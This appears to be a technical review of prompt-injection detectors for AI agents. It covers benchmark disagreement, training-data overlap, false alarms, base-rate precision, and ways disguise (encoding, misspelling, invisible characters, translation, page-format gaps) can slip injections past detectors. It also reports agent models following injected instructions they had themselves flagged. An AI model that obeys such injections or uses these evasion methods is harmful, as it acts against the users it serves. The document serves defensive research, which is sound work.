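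Google also searched Common Crawl for popular injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to influence search rankings, and attempts by site owners to keep AI agents away. It found few serious attempts to steal data, but acknowledged that its method "might miss uncommon signatures". It counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

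On this evidence, the known injections on the public web are crude and repetitive, and good detectors catch nearly all of them. That is useful because those attacks are in circulation now. But the evidence gives little information about more carefully written attacks, or about attacks in private email, which none of these surveys covers systematically.

### Fifteen detectors, three tests

If a high score reflected a general ability to recognise injections, a detector that did well on one test would tend to do well on others. Liu checked this in October 2026 with fifteen small detectors and three public tests. AgentDojo simulates an agent that works with office software, travel bookings, a bank account and a messaging service. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and answers to programming questions, with attacks inserted at the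 start, middle or end, and does not test agents.

Both agent tests come with the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned, to get outputs that were certainly harmless. To create the injected outputs, Liu inserted AgentDojo's own attacks in the places it provides for them. τ-bench has no such places, so Liu appended attacks from another collection, InjecAgent, to product names, as a dishonest marketplace seller could.

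Liu labelled outputs as injected by comparing them with a clean run, after first trying to search them for the attack's text. AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines when it formats a record, so the search missed one of the attacks entirely and marked every output containing it as harmless. Correct detections of those outputs would have counted as false alarms.

Liu set a separate threshold for each detector on each test, so that 1% of the harmless texts scored above it. The table shows the resulting detection rates for seven of the detectors and one of the two general models Liu used as judges.

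| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

Some of these numbers are less precise than they look. The AgentDojo set has 585 harmless outputs, so only five can exceed the threshold, and a few unusual ones can shift it a lot. Liu gives a 95% interval of 27% to 75% for the Llama judge's 55.3%. The 100% for Horizon-Labs on τ-bench covers 584 injected outputs, but these contain only 62 different attacks, all in product names. Most of the differences within a row are still far too large to be due to chance.

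Kendall's τ (no relation to τ-bench) measures how well two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of detectors and check whether the two tests put the pair in the same order. Then

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The 15 detectors form 105 pairs. BIPIA and AgentDojo rank 53 of them in the same order and 52 in the opposite order, so τ is 1/105, or 0.01. Choosing the detector with the higher BIPIA score from one of these pairs would therefore give the better one on AgentDojo only about half the time.

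The two agent tests agree somewhat better with each other, ranking 67 pairs of detectors in the same order and 38 in the opposite order, for a τ of 0.28. Unrelated rankings of fifteen detectors would produce agreement or disagreement at least that strong about one time in six. There may be a weak relationship, but fifteen detectors are too few to establish it. The agent tests agree more closely on false-positive rates, with a τ of 0.67.

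PIGuard's reversal is the most striking because people had relied on its good results. Liu points out that Mozilla.ai had concluded in 2025, from BIPIA's email and table tasks, that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. On AgentDojo, PIGuard flags 73% of the injected outputs at its default threshold, so the injections are mostly within the 512 tokens it can read. But it also flags 20% of the harmless outputs, and it scores some of those as high as nearly any attack. For example, it gave a score of 1.00 to a bank's confirmation that a password had changed. Raising the threshold until only 1% of harmless outputs exceed it leaves almost every attack below it. PIGuard's AUROC on this set is 0.83, which looks respectable despite these failures.

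### What the detectors had already seen

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for material from the tests. The data contained 1,116 complete emails, tables and code answers from BIPIA, some with attacks and some without. It included 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and the data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half but none of the attacks in the test half.

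Li and Liu's 95.1% comes entirely from attacks in the test half, which they had not used for training. Including the training half raises the figure only to 97.9%. But the detector had trained on the same kind of attack in the same kind of document, sometimes in the same email. Training on one half of a collection and testing on the other is normal practice in machine learning, and the resulting score holds for texts that resemble the collection.

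PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short standalone prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu placed all 62 in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack it had seen in training and 55.8% of those with an attack it had not. Training on an attack's wording therefore gave no advantage when the surrounding text was new. The unseen group has only nine attacks, so noise could hide a small benefit, but a large one would probably have shown.

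Horizon-Labs' developers, by contrast, trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched the five public sources of this kind in its training set and found no attacks from BIPIA or InjecAgent and none of AgentDojo's templates. Horizon-Labs still scored highest on both agent tests. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form, and that overlap in the attacks themselves matters much less.

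That conclusion fits the data, but it rests on only two detectors because too little has been published about the other thirteen to audit them. Horizon-Labs also differs from PIGuard in ways unrelated to training data, since it is larger, newer and able to process four times as much text at once. Searching for exact copies would also miss paraphrases. Prompt Guard 2 is hard to reconcile with the conclusion too, because its documentation mentions no training on agent inputs, yet it caught more than half of the injections in both agent tests. The style of the attacks may explain this. AgentDojo's templates are blunt commands addressed to the model, which Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to flag. It caught only a tenth of BIPIA's attacks, which are often ordinary-looking requests.

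The two judges show how well general models do without training for this task. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo came out, so its 55.3% score cannot come from memorizing the test. General models can thus catch more than half of these attacks, but a small detector with the right training data does better.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Fomin (2026) measured the same effect with detectors trained for the experiment. These were probes trained on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts in total, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and harmless material. Fomin compared two ways of testing them. The usual way is to split all the texts at random into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, so every dataset contributes to both training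 and testing. The other is to train on all but one of the datasets and test on the one left out.

AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. This means that a random harmless text scored higher than a random attack 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as often. Probes on three other models lost between 8 and 16.5 points of AUROC.

Part of the explanation may be that a detector can do well by recognising the dataset. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so a detector that has learned to recognise corporate emails from one archive can label them all harmless, whatever they ask for. A separate classifier, using the model's internal features, correctly identified which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time. But dataset recognition can't be the full explanation, because accuracy also fell on datasets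 with both kinds of text. On one that is half attacks, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Fomin also tried seven techniques for making detectors less dependent on their training sources, and the best gained only 0.7 percentage points.

The size of the loss was also hard to predict, so operators can't rely on the average to estimate it for their own data. On one mixed dataset, the Llama probe lost barely a point of accuracy. With InjecAgent held out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks, while a probe of the same design on a small Qwen model caught none.

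Fomin also tested some released detectors on the collection, and the results support keeping the two detection tasks separate. Llama Guard, which Meta built to recognise harmful content, caught 97.4% of the plainly harmful requests but 27.4% of the indirect injections. ProtectAI v2, built to detect injections, caught 8% of the indirect injections and none of the harmful requests.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* found a similar decline with a different kind of detector, a fine-tuned text classifier combined with hand-written rules. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 96% of attacks from the same sources as its training data, 59% on a mixture of two other collections, and 31% on a third, larger one. The classifier was trained on only 694 texts, so a better-trained one might have declined less. The study also tested LLM Guard, a product that uses ProtectAI v2. LLM Guard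 caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on a set whose harmless texts imitate the wording of attacks. On the larger collection, where the classifier caught only 31%, LLM Guard caught the most attacks of any detector tested.

Detectors of harmful requests have the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts from outside public collections, and suggests that the detectors may have been trained on the public prompts.

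These studies used different detectors and data, but in all of them the scores fell when the texts came from a new source, by amounts ranging from negligible to nearly total. Someone choosing a detector for an agent would get the closest thing to a dependable score by testing it on that agent's own tool outputs with attacks inserted, which is Liu's main recommendation. Liu's agent tests are simulations whose records are tidier than real web pages and documents.

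### Recognising an injection and resisting it

An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives little support for the idea that a model able to recognise injections when asked will also refuse to follow them while it works, so choosing a detector may still be necessary. The fifteen general models both classified attacked pages and worked on them. In the task runs, the models had simulated tools for actions such as sending email and submitting forms, and GPT-5.4 judged whether they had followed the injection.

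Models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74.15%) the same model had flagged the page in the classification test. The fifteen models' average detection rate on these pages, calculated the same way as for the HTML pages, is about 78%, so the injections that models followed were almost as likely to be flagged as injections in general. The comparison is rough, because models that follow many injections count for more in the first figure than in the second, but it gives no sign that models mainly follow the attacks they cannot recognise.

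Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages and Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8%, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 alone may account for as many as 40% of the 8,182 cases. Llama 3.1 8B missed the injection and then followed it on 19% of pages. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both catch about 98% of the attacks on HTML pages, so you couldn't tell from their detection scores which is the safer agent.

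The 74% may look worse than it is, partly because the experiment defined following an injection broadly. GPT-5.4 counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including an attempted tool call that would not have worked, or an answer in a tone or format that only the injection had asked for. Chen and colleagues also ran a stricter test on 1,024 tasks, in which an attack succeeded only if it achieved its whole goal. In that test, the original injections succeeded on 2.05% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 0.49% against GPT-5.5. The two tests differ in other ways too, but much of what the first counted as following was probably only partial compliance.

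Flagging a page is also weak evidence that a model recognised the injection, because a model that flagged every page would be counted as recognising every injection it followed. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 69% of the clean pages, and Sonnet 5 flagged 21%. Some of the 8,182 flags must therefore have been responses to something on the page other than the injection.

Neither point removes the gap. Sonnet 5 flagged about 98% of the attacked pages and 21% of the clean ones, so the injections must have triggered most of the flags on attacked pages. Yet the model still followed a fifth of the injections to some degree. The difference in instructions is one plausible cause. In the classification test, the model's only job was to look for manipulation. As an agent, it had instructions to complete the user's request without pausing for confirmation, and the request didn't mention attacks.

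*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) offers a possible explanation based on models' internal computation. The study tested five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each acting as a company's customer service agent, on 300 queries, some of which contained attacks. In the main test model, Qwen3-4B, a probe could detect from the early layers whether an attack was present. But interventions before layer 19 rarely changed whether the model complied, and interventions at layer 24 had the most effect. The model could therefore comply with an attack even though information about it was available well before the computation that settled the response. The attacks came from users in a chat and the model was small, so large agents that read web pages may work differently.

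The gap gives operators a reason to add a separate screening step, even when the agent's own model is the best detector available. If each of the fifteen models had first classified every page and skipped the ones it flagged, 8,182 of the 11,035 injections that the agents followed would never have reached them. The other 2,853 would still have reached them, and the agents would also have lost every clean page the models flagged by mistake.

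## How many of their alarms are false?

Users also lose any harmless text that a detector flags by mistake. Many of these mistakes come from over-defence, which means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack in topic, wording or format. For example, a developer who asks how prompt injection works uses much of the vocabulary of a real injection. The number of false alarms also depends on how much harmless text is screened. If a detector screens a thousand harmless pages for every attacked one, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms per attack.

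### Harmless text about security

PIDS-Bench, which Shire and Kim published in September 2026, measures over-defence (flagging harmless texts as malicious) as well as detection. They trained three detectors on 27,093 texts. One weighs single words and pairs of words, and the other two are fine-tuned versions of the small language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa. On new texts from the same sources as the training data, the DeBERTa detector had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts.

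They then gave the detectors 872 harmless prompts from three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. A topic filter selected prompts that discussed security, system prompts, prompt design or similar subjects, without using any detector's output. At a threshold of 0.5, the DeBERTa detector flagged 31.4% of them and the other two flagged about 46%. Mislabelled attacks are unlikely to explain these rates. Two people separately checked 200 prompts from a larger set that includes these 872. The first judged 197 to be harmless, and the second gave the same judgement as the first on 199 of the 200.

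Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim's target was an F1 of at least 0.95 with false alarms on at most 10% of these prompts, and none of the three detectors met it at any threshold. With F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false-alarm rate was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-based detector and 27.7% for DistilBERT. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector scored 32% of the larger set of harmless prompts at 0.9 or more and 63% at 0.1 or less. Few prompts scored in between, so a small adjustment makes little difference, and a threshold high enough to let the top-scoring harmless prompts through would also let attacks through.

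The word-based detector's weights are easy to read and give some idea of where such scores come from. Apart from very common words, "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" were among the words it weighted most heavily as evidence of an attack. It gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Shire and Kim couldn't inspect the other two detectors this way, but phrasing clearly affects them too. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the prompts that assigned the model a role, set up an imaginary scenario or told it to run something, compared with 25% of the rest.

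An obvious remedy is to train on more harmless text of this kind. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples with security-related language and retrained both language-model detectors. The table shows how many harmless prompts each detector flagged among the public prompts and another 600 that Shire and Kim had written for the test.

| Harmless prompts | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
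|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The extra examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in a similar way, but barely reduced them on the public prompts. DistilBERT's seven-point improvement there could be due to chance, as its results varied a lot across five training runs. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra examples instead of 419 made no consistent difference. Examples taken from the public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim didn't try that. A developer who wrote both the extra training examples and the test would wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

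The 31% false-positive rate applies to prompts chosen because they are difficult, so an application's overall rate depends on how much of its text is like them. Suppose DeBERTa flags 31.4% of harmless prompts about security and 1.2% of other harmless prompts. If 2% of an application's harmless prompts are about security, its overall false-positive rate is 1.8%. If half are, as might be true of an assistant for a security team, the rate is about 16%.

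At their default thresholds, four released detectors flagged very different shares of the 872 public prompts: 82.5% for DeBERTa-PI, 23.7% for Llama Guard 3, 10.2% for Prompt Guard 2 and 8.3% for ProtectAI v2. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 missed more than half of the attacks in the ordinary test, while ProtectAI v2 caught 86%. ProtectAI v2 looks like a reasonable choice by these figures, although it flagged 41% of the prompts that Shire and Kim wrote themselves.

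### Records, markup and wrappers

ProtectAI v2 looks much worse when it screens an agent's tool outputs. Liu found that it flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench. The flagged outputs were records and confirmations that contained no instructions. The bank confirmation that PIGuard scored at 1.00 contained only the words "Password updated." and a field name. The user had asked the agent to change a password and pay a bill, so a system that stops at every alarm would have left the bill unpaid.

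Liu also measured how much of this comes from formatting. AgentDojo presents records in YAML, a plain-text format in which each value follows the name of its field. Removing the field names reduced PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate at the same threshold barely changed (74.3% before and 73.1% after). Stripping the markup from software projects' documentation pages reduced PIGuard's false-positive rate from 24.6% to 5.6%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of a text. When Liu labelled τ-bench's outputs "tool result" instead of "other", Sheltron's false-positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

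These changes are free and worth making, but they don't turn a poorly matched detector into a good one. With the field names removed and the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections.

Shire and Kim instead added formatting to harmless text, wrapping 333 of their security-related prompts in three ways. DeBERTa flagged 72% of the prompts when they were values in JSON, 80% when they were surrounded by padding text, and 92% when they followed an opening that imitated a system prompt. It had flagged 38% of the full set of 1,472 unwrapped prompts. DeBERTa-PI flagged every wrapped prompt. The results for the imitation system prompt are the hardest to interpret, because one could argue that such an opening is suspicious whatever follows it. That argument doesn't apply to JSON, because many tools return text in that format.

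Some detectors raise far fewer false alarms. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless tool outputs in Liu's two agent tests, and the larger one flagged 0.6% in AgentDojo and none in τ-bench. Horizon-Labs flagged none in AgentDojo and 0.7% in τ-bench. All three also caught more than half of the injections in each test at a 1% false-positive rate, so their low false-alarm rates aren't simply the result of never flagging anything.

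A detector that flags none of *n* independent harmless texts could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That upper limit is 0.9% for AgentDojo's 339 outputs and 0.2% for τ-bench's 1,533. The tidy records in these simulations are very different from security-related prompts, of which Prompt Guard 2 flagged one in ten.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

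A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, depends on the base rate, the share of the text it screens that contains attacks.

Suppose a detector screens *N* texts with a base rate of π. There are πN attacks, and with a detection rate of *t* the detector flags tπN of them. There are (1 − π)N harmless texts, and with a false-positive rate of *f* it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms cancels *N* and gives

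precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to software that watches computer networks for intruders. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is the common error of ignoring how rare the disease is.

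Axelsson's hypothetical network produced a million log records a day, and twenty of them came from two intrusions. Even a detector that flagged all twenty would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

The next table applies the same calculation to the web pages in BrowseSafe++, using the rates that Chen and colleagues measured. It assumes that an agent reads 10,000 HTML pages and that 100 of them contain injections, whereas half of the pages in that test do.

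| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision at 1% base rate | Precision at 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | 134 | 42% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 399 | 17% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 1,418 | 6% | 0.7% |

For GPT-6 Astra, the precision in the fourth column is 0.01 × 0.965 / (0.01 × 0.965 + 0.99 × 0.143), or 6.4%. On the balanced test pages, its precision is 87%. The difference comes entirely from the mix of pages, since the error rates are the same in both cases.

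When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision far more than catching more attacks does. If BrowseSafe-Guard caught every attack instead of 98%, its precision at a 1% base rate would rise by less than one percentage point. Halving its false-positive rate would raise precision from 42% to 59%. As a rule of thumb, if a detector catches nearly all attacks, about half of its alarms are real when its false-positive rate equals the base rate.

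Shire and Kim made this calculation for their own detectors, with the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data.

| Share of attacks | DeBERTa precision | DistilBERT precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.0% | 3.8% |

These figures use the low false-positive rates from the ordinary test. DeBERTa flagged 31% of the harmless public prompts related to security. If all harmless traffic resembled those prompts and one input in 100 were an attack, about 3% of DeBERTa's alarms would be real attacks, instead of 43%.

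Jacob and colleagues designed PromptShield for settings where attacks are rare, and measured detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In their own test, PromptShield caught 65.3% of the injections, while the first version of Prompt Guard caught 9.4%. If 1% of inputs contained injections, 87% of PromptShield's alarms would be correct, compared with 49% of Prompt Guard's. PromptShield misses about a third of the attacks, but its alarms are much more likely to be correct than those of a detector that catches nearly everything and flags 14% of harmless pages. But its developers trained it on data from the same benchmark, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar text.

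False alarms have also been a problem in a related field, the detection of malicious commands that misuse a computer's own system programs. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, trained a set of classifiers to recognise such commands. Their average accuracy on test data was 99.4%, but on a live stream of commands from many computers they produced far more false alarms than expected. Stamp attributed this to the base rate of malicious commands. Some of the excess may also have come from commands unlike those in the training data.

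### How common are injections?

Nobody has published a direct measurement of how often deployed agents encounter injections in what they read. In their survey of the public web, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, or about eight in a million. At that base rate, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise about 1,700 false alarms for every correct one.

That estimate is too low in some respects, because the phrase search missed differently worded injections and the archive leaves out email and most social media. Agents also don't read pages at random. But many of the confirmed injections were pranks or attempts to keep AI systems from using a site's content, so the share that could harm a user is smaller.

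The survey also shows that harmless text often contains an attacker's exact phrases. Of the 27,860 phrase matches in Common Crawl, only 12,075 (43%) were instructions aimed at an AI system. The others included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. When Google did its own search, most of the initial matches were also harmless texts, such as research papers and security articles.

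The candidate pages for BrowseSafe++ give some indication of how often a deployed browser agent raises false alarms. The agent's injection classifier flagged about 603,000 of these pages in just over a year, and the search for text patterns supplied the rest. The three models' vote confirmed 58,036 pages in total. The classifier's precision was therefore at most 58,036/603,000, or 9.6%, and lower if some of the confirmed pages came only from the pattern search.

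This upper bound is rough. The 603,000 pages were counted before Chen and colleagues removed about 59,000 duplicates from the whole collection, and if all of those came from the classifier's share, the bound rises to 10.7%. The vote may also have rejected some real injections, which would make the classifier's precision higher than calculated. The classifier's operator may also have chosen a low threshold to miss as few attacks as possible. Still, roughly nine in ten of its alarms were on pages where the voting models did not find an injection.

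Rearranging the precision formula turns this into an estimate of the base rate:

π / (1 − π) = precision / (1 − precision) × f / t

The classifier's error rates aren't public, so any values for *f* and *t* are guesses. If it caught 90% of injections and flagged 5% of harmless pages, a precision of 9.6% would mean a base rate of about 0.6%. If it flagged only 1% of harmless pages, the base rate would be about 0.12%. For the base rate to be 1%, it would have to flag more than 8% of harmless pages. The 1% base rate in the worked example therefore probably overstates the detectors' precision, at least for an agent that browses the web.

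### False alarms over a whole task

The harm from false alarms doesn't depend on the base rate of attacks, because a user whose agent never meets an attack can still lose work. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged at least one of its harmless outputs. The table gives the results at each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo: outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | τ-bench: outputs flagged | τ-bench: tasks blocked |
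|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in a task with *n* outputs would be 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the false alarm rate per output. AgentDojo's 97 tasks average 3.5 outputs each, so the formula predicts that PIGuard would block about 71% of them, but it blocked 60%. Part of the difference arises because tasks vary in length, and part probably because false alarms cluster, since a detector that flags one bank record will tend to flag the next. For Wolf Defender, which rarely raises false alarms, the formula matches the measured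 3.1%.

These tasks are short, but an agent that researches a purchase or works through an inbox may read a hundred outputs. At that length, even Horizon-Labs' 0.7% false-positive rate would give about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a rate of about one in 2,000. Because false alarms cluster, the real risk is somewhat lower, but certain tasks will fail every time the user tries them.

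### Making false alarms cheaper

A detector with low precision can still be useful, because blocking a flagged page is worthwhile if the expected harm from letting it through exceeds the expected harm from blocking it by mistake. At a 1% base rate, GPT-6 Astra raises about 15 false alarms for each real one, so blocking the pages it flags is worthwhile only if an attack does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. For BrowseSafe-Guard, the ratio is only 1.4.

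This assumes that every unblocked attack would succeed, but most would fail. In the stricter of Chen and colleagues' two agent tests, the original injections fully achieved their goal in about 2% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5. At that success rate, the ratios rise to about 700 for GPT-6 Astra and 70 for BrowseSafe-Guard. An attack that steals tax documents could easily be 700 times as bad as a skipped web page, but one that only changes the tone of a summary could not.

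Checking each alarm with a second detector, as in a cascade, can reduce the proportion of false alarms. Attacks make up a much larger share of the pages the second detector checks, because the first has already removed most of the harmless ones. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 rechecked the 232 pages that BrowseSafe-Guard flags in the example of 10,000 pages, and the two detectors made independent mistakes. Opus would confirm about 78 of the 98 real attacks and only 5 of the 134 false alarms. Precision would rise from 42% to about 94%, but the combined detection rate would fall from 98% to 78%. With GPT-6 Astra instead, precision would be about 83% and the detection rate about 95%.

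In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since a page that quotes an injection to explain it may well mislead both detectors. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* discusses detectors that pass uncertain cases to a more expensive model or a human. This helps when scores are near the threshold, but Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector was confidently wrong about nearly a third of their harmless prompts. An operator who rechecked only the uncertain cases would miss those false alarms, so every alarm needs a second check.

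People could also make the final decisions, but their attention is limited. Axelsson believed that frequent false alarms would quickly teach a security officer to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate, though he had no experiment to support this. Ordinary users, who mostly want their task finished, seem at least as likely to learn to ignore them. With GPT-6 Astra at a 1% base rate, they would see about 15 false alarms for each real one.

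An operator can also respond to an alarm with something milder than blocking. After working with live data, Stamp advised against turning every detection directly into an alert, or at least recommended filtering detections first, for example with a list of commands known to be safe. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly while ignoring them all makes the system useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. For an agent, a milder response might be to keep reading after an alarm but ask the user before sending a message or making a payment. A false alarm would then lead to one extra question, or none if the task only involves reading. This would not protect against injections that only distort an answer, because the agent would ask only before a consequential action.

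Precision is higher where attacks are more common. At a base rate of 10%, GPT-6 Astra's precision would be 43% and BrowseSafe-Guard's 89%. Injections are spread very unevenly over the web. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in Common Crawl all came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts, and some site operators put them in the headers sent with their pages. An agent may therefore read thousands of clean sites and then one where most pages contain an injection. In BrowseSafe++, 57% of the injections are in user-written sections of web pages, shared documents, or emails and other messages, where outsiders can easily add text. But we can't calculate a base rate for any of these without also knowing how many harmless ones there are.

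An operator could still set a lower threshold for unsolicited email than for the company's own database, accepting more false alarms where an attack is more plausible. Shire and Kim warn that basing the threshold on something the attacker controls, such as a text's format, may create a new way around the detector. The application should instead base it on information the application records itself, such as which tool returned the text.

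## Can detectors see through encoding and altered spelling?

The detection rates so far come mostly from attacks in plain text, usually English. Chen and colleagues labelled only 17 of the 38,675 injections in BrowseSafe++ as encoded. Attackers may rarely disguise their injections, but the dataset may also have missed some that were disguised.

Encoding an attack or altering its spelling leaves its instructions unchanged. The disguise succeeds only if the detector can't understand the text but the model doing the task can, because an agent can't follow instructions that its model can't read.

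### What each disguise exploits

Altered spelling can get past a detector because of the way models split text into tokens. The software that does this matches the text against a fixed list of words and fragments, so one changed letter can turn a familiar word into several rare fragments. A small detector may have been trained on too few examples to connect those fragments with the word. Larger models have been trained on far more misspelled and oddly typed text, and they can often recover the meaning.

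Invisible characters can break up words in the same way, but the words still look normal to a reader. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some with no visible shape, such as those that control how neighbouring letters join.

An encoding rewrites the whole text by a fixed rule, as email programs do with attachments. The encoded text contains none of the words a detector learned to associate with attacks, but a capable model may be able to decode it or have a tool that can. A theorem about filters weaker than the model they protect relies on the same difference in ability. Translation into another language exploits a simpler weakness, which is that most detectors learned mainly from English examples.

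The last kind of disguise depends on how the application processes web pages. A page exists in several forms, including its source code, the page a visitor sees, and simplified text for an agent. If the detector and the agent read different forms, the agent can receive an injection that the detector never checked. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of the injections they confirmed were invisible to visitors. More than half were in the headers that accompany a page, which an agent receives only if its software passes them on.

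### Disguises the detector has seen before

Shire and Kim tested detectors on 405 injections with changed or invisible characters. Their two fine-tuned detectors caught about 99% of them and their word-based detector caught 96.5%. All three had trained on the same kinds of disguise, so these results don't show how they would handle a new kind.

The four released detectors had not trained on Shire and Kim's data, though their makers may have used similar examples.

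| Detector | Ordinary test injections caught | Disguised injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 85.8% | 90.6% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 48.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 36.9% | 32.3% |

Prompt Guard 2 missed about two thirds of the disguised injections, but it also missed 63% of the injections in the ordinary test. That test includes the 405 disguised injections, which make up about a fifth of it. Without them, Prompt Guard 2's detection rate on the ordinary test would be about 38%, so disguise raises its miss rate by perhaps six points. The other three detectors caught a larger share of the disguised injections.

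The odd characters may themselves have made those injections look suspicious. The disguised injections may also have been blunter in content, since the comparison uses two different sets of attacks rather than the same attacks with and without a disguise.

Shire and Kim's fine-tuned detectors also caught nearly all of 145 encoded attacks. But the same language model had paraphrased many of the encoded attacks in both the training and test data, and Shire and Kim describe the result as an upper bound.

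### One page in four forms

Chen and colleagues gave detectors the same pages in four formats: HTML, Markdown, the accessibility tree (the outline for screen readers), and screenshots. A language model checked that each injection appeared in all four. If an injection was missing from any of them, they moved it elsewhere on the page, and they dropped the pair if that failed too. The test therefore excludes injections that disappear in some formats, and measures only how the format affects detection when the injection is present.

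Each cell below gives the detection rate, calculated from the published accuracy as before, followed by the false-positive rate.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% | 93% / 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% / 45.9% | 88% / 33.3% | 90% / 26.4% | 83% / 28.1% |
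| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% / 66.9% | 94% / 68.7% | 98% / 71.1% | 64% / 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95% / 48.4% | 72% / 28.8% | 90% / 39.5% | 25% / 6.7% |

GPT-6 Astra's results hardly depended on the form of the page. BrowseSafe-Guard raised at least four times as many false alarms in the other forms as in HTML. GPT-5.4 nano caught 95% of attacks in HTML and 25% in screenshots. Part of that drop came from flagging fewer pages of any kind, since its false alarms fell too. But the gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate also shrank from 46 points to 18, so it became worse at telling attacked pages from clean ones.

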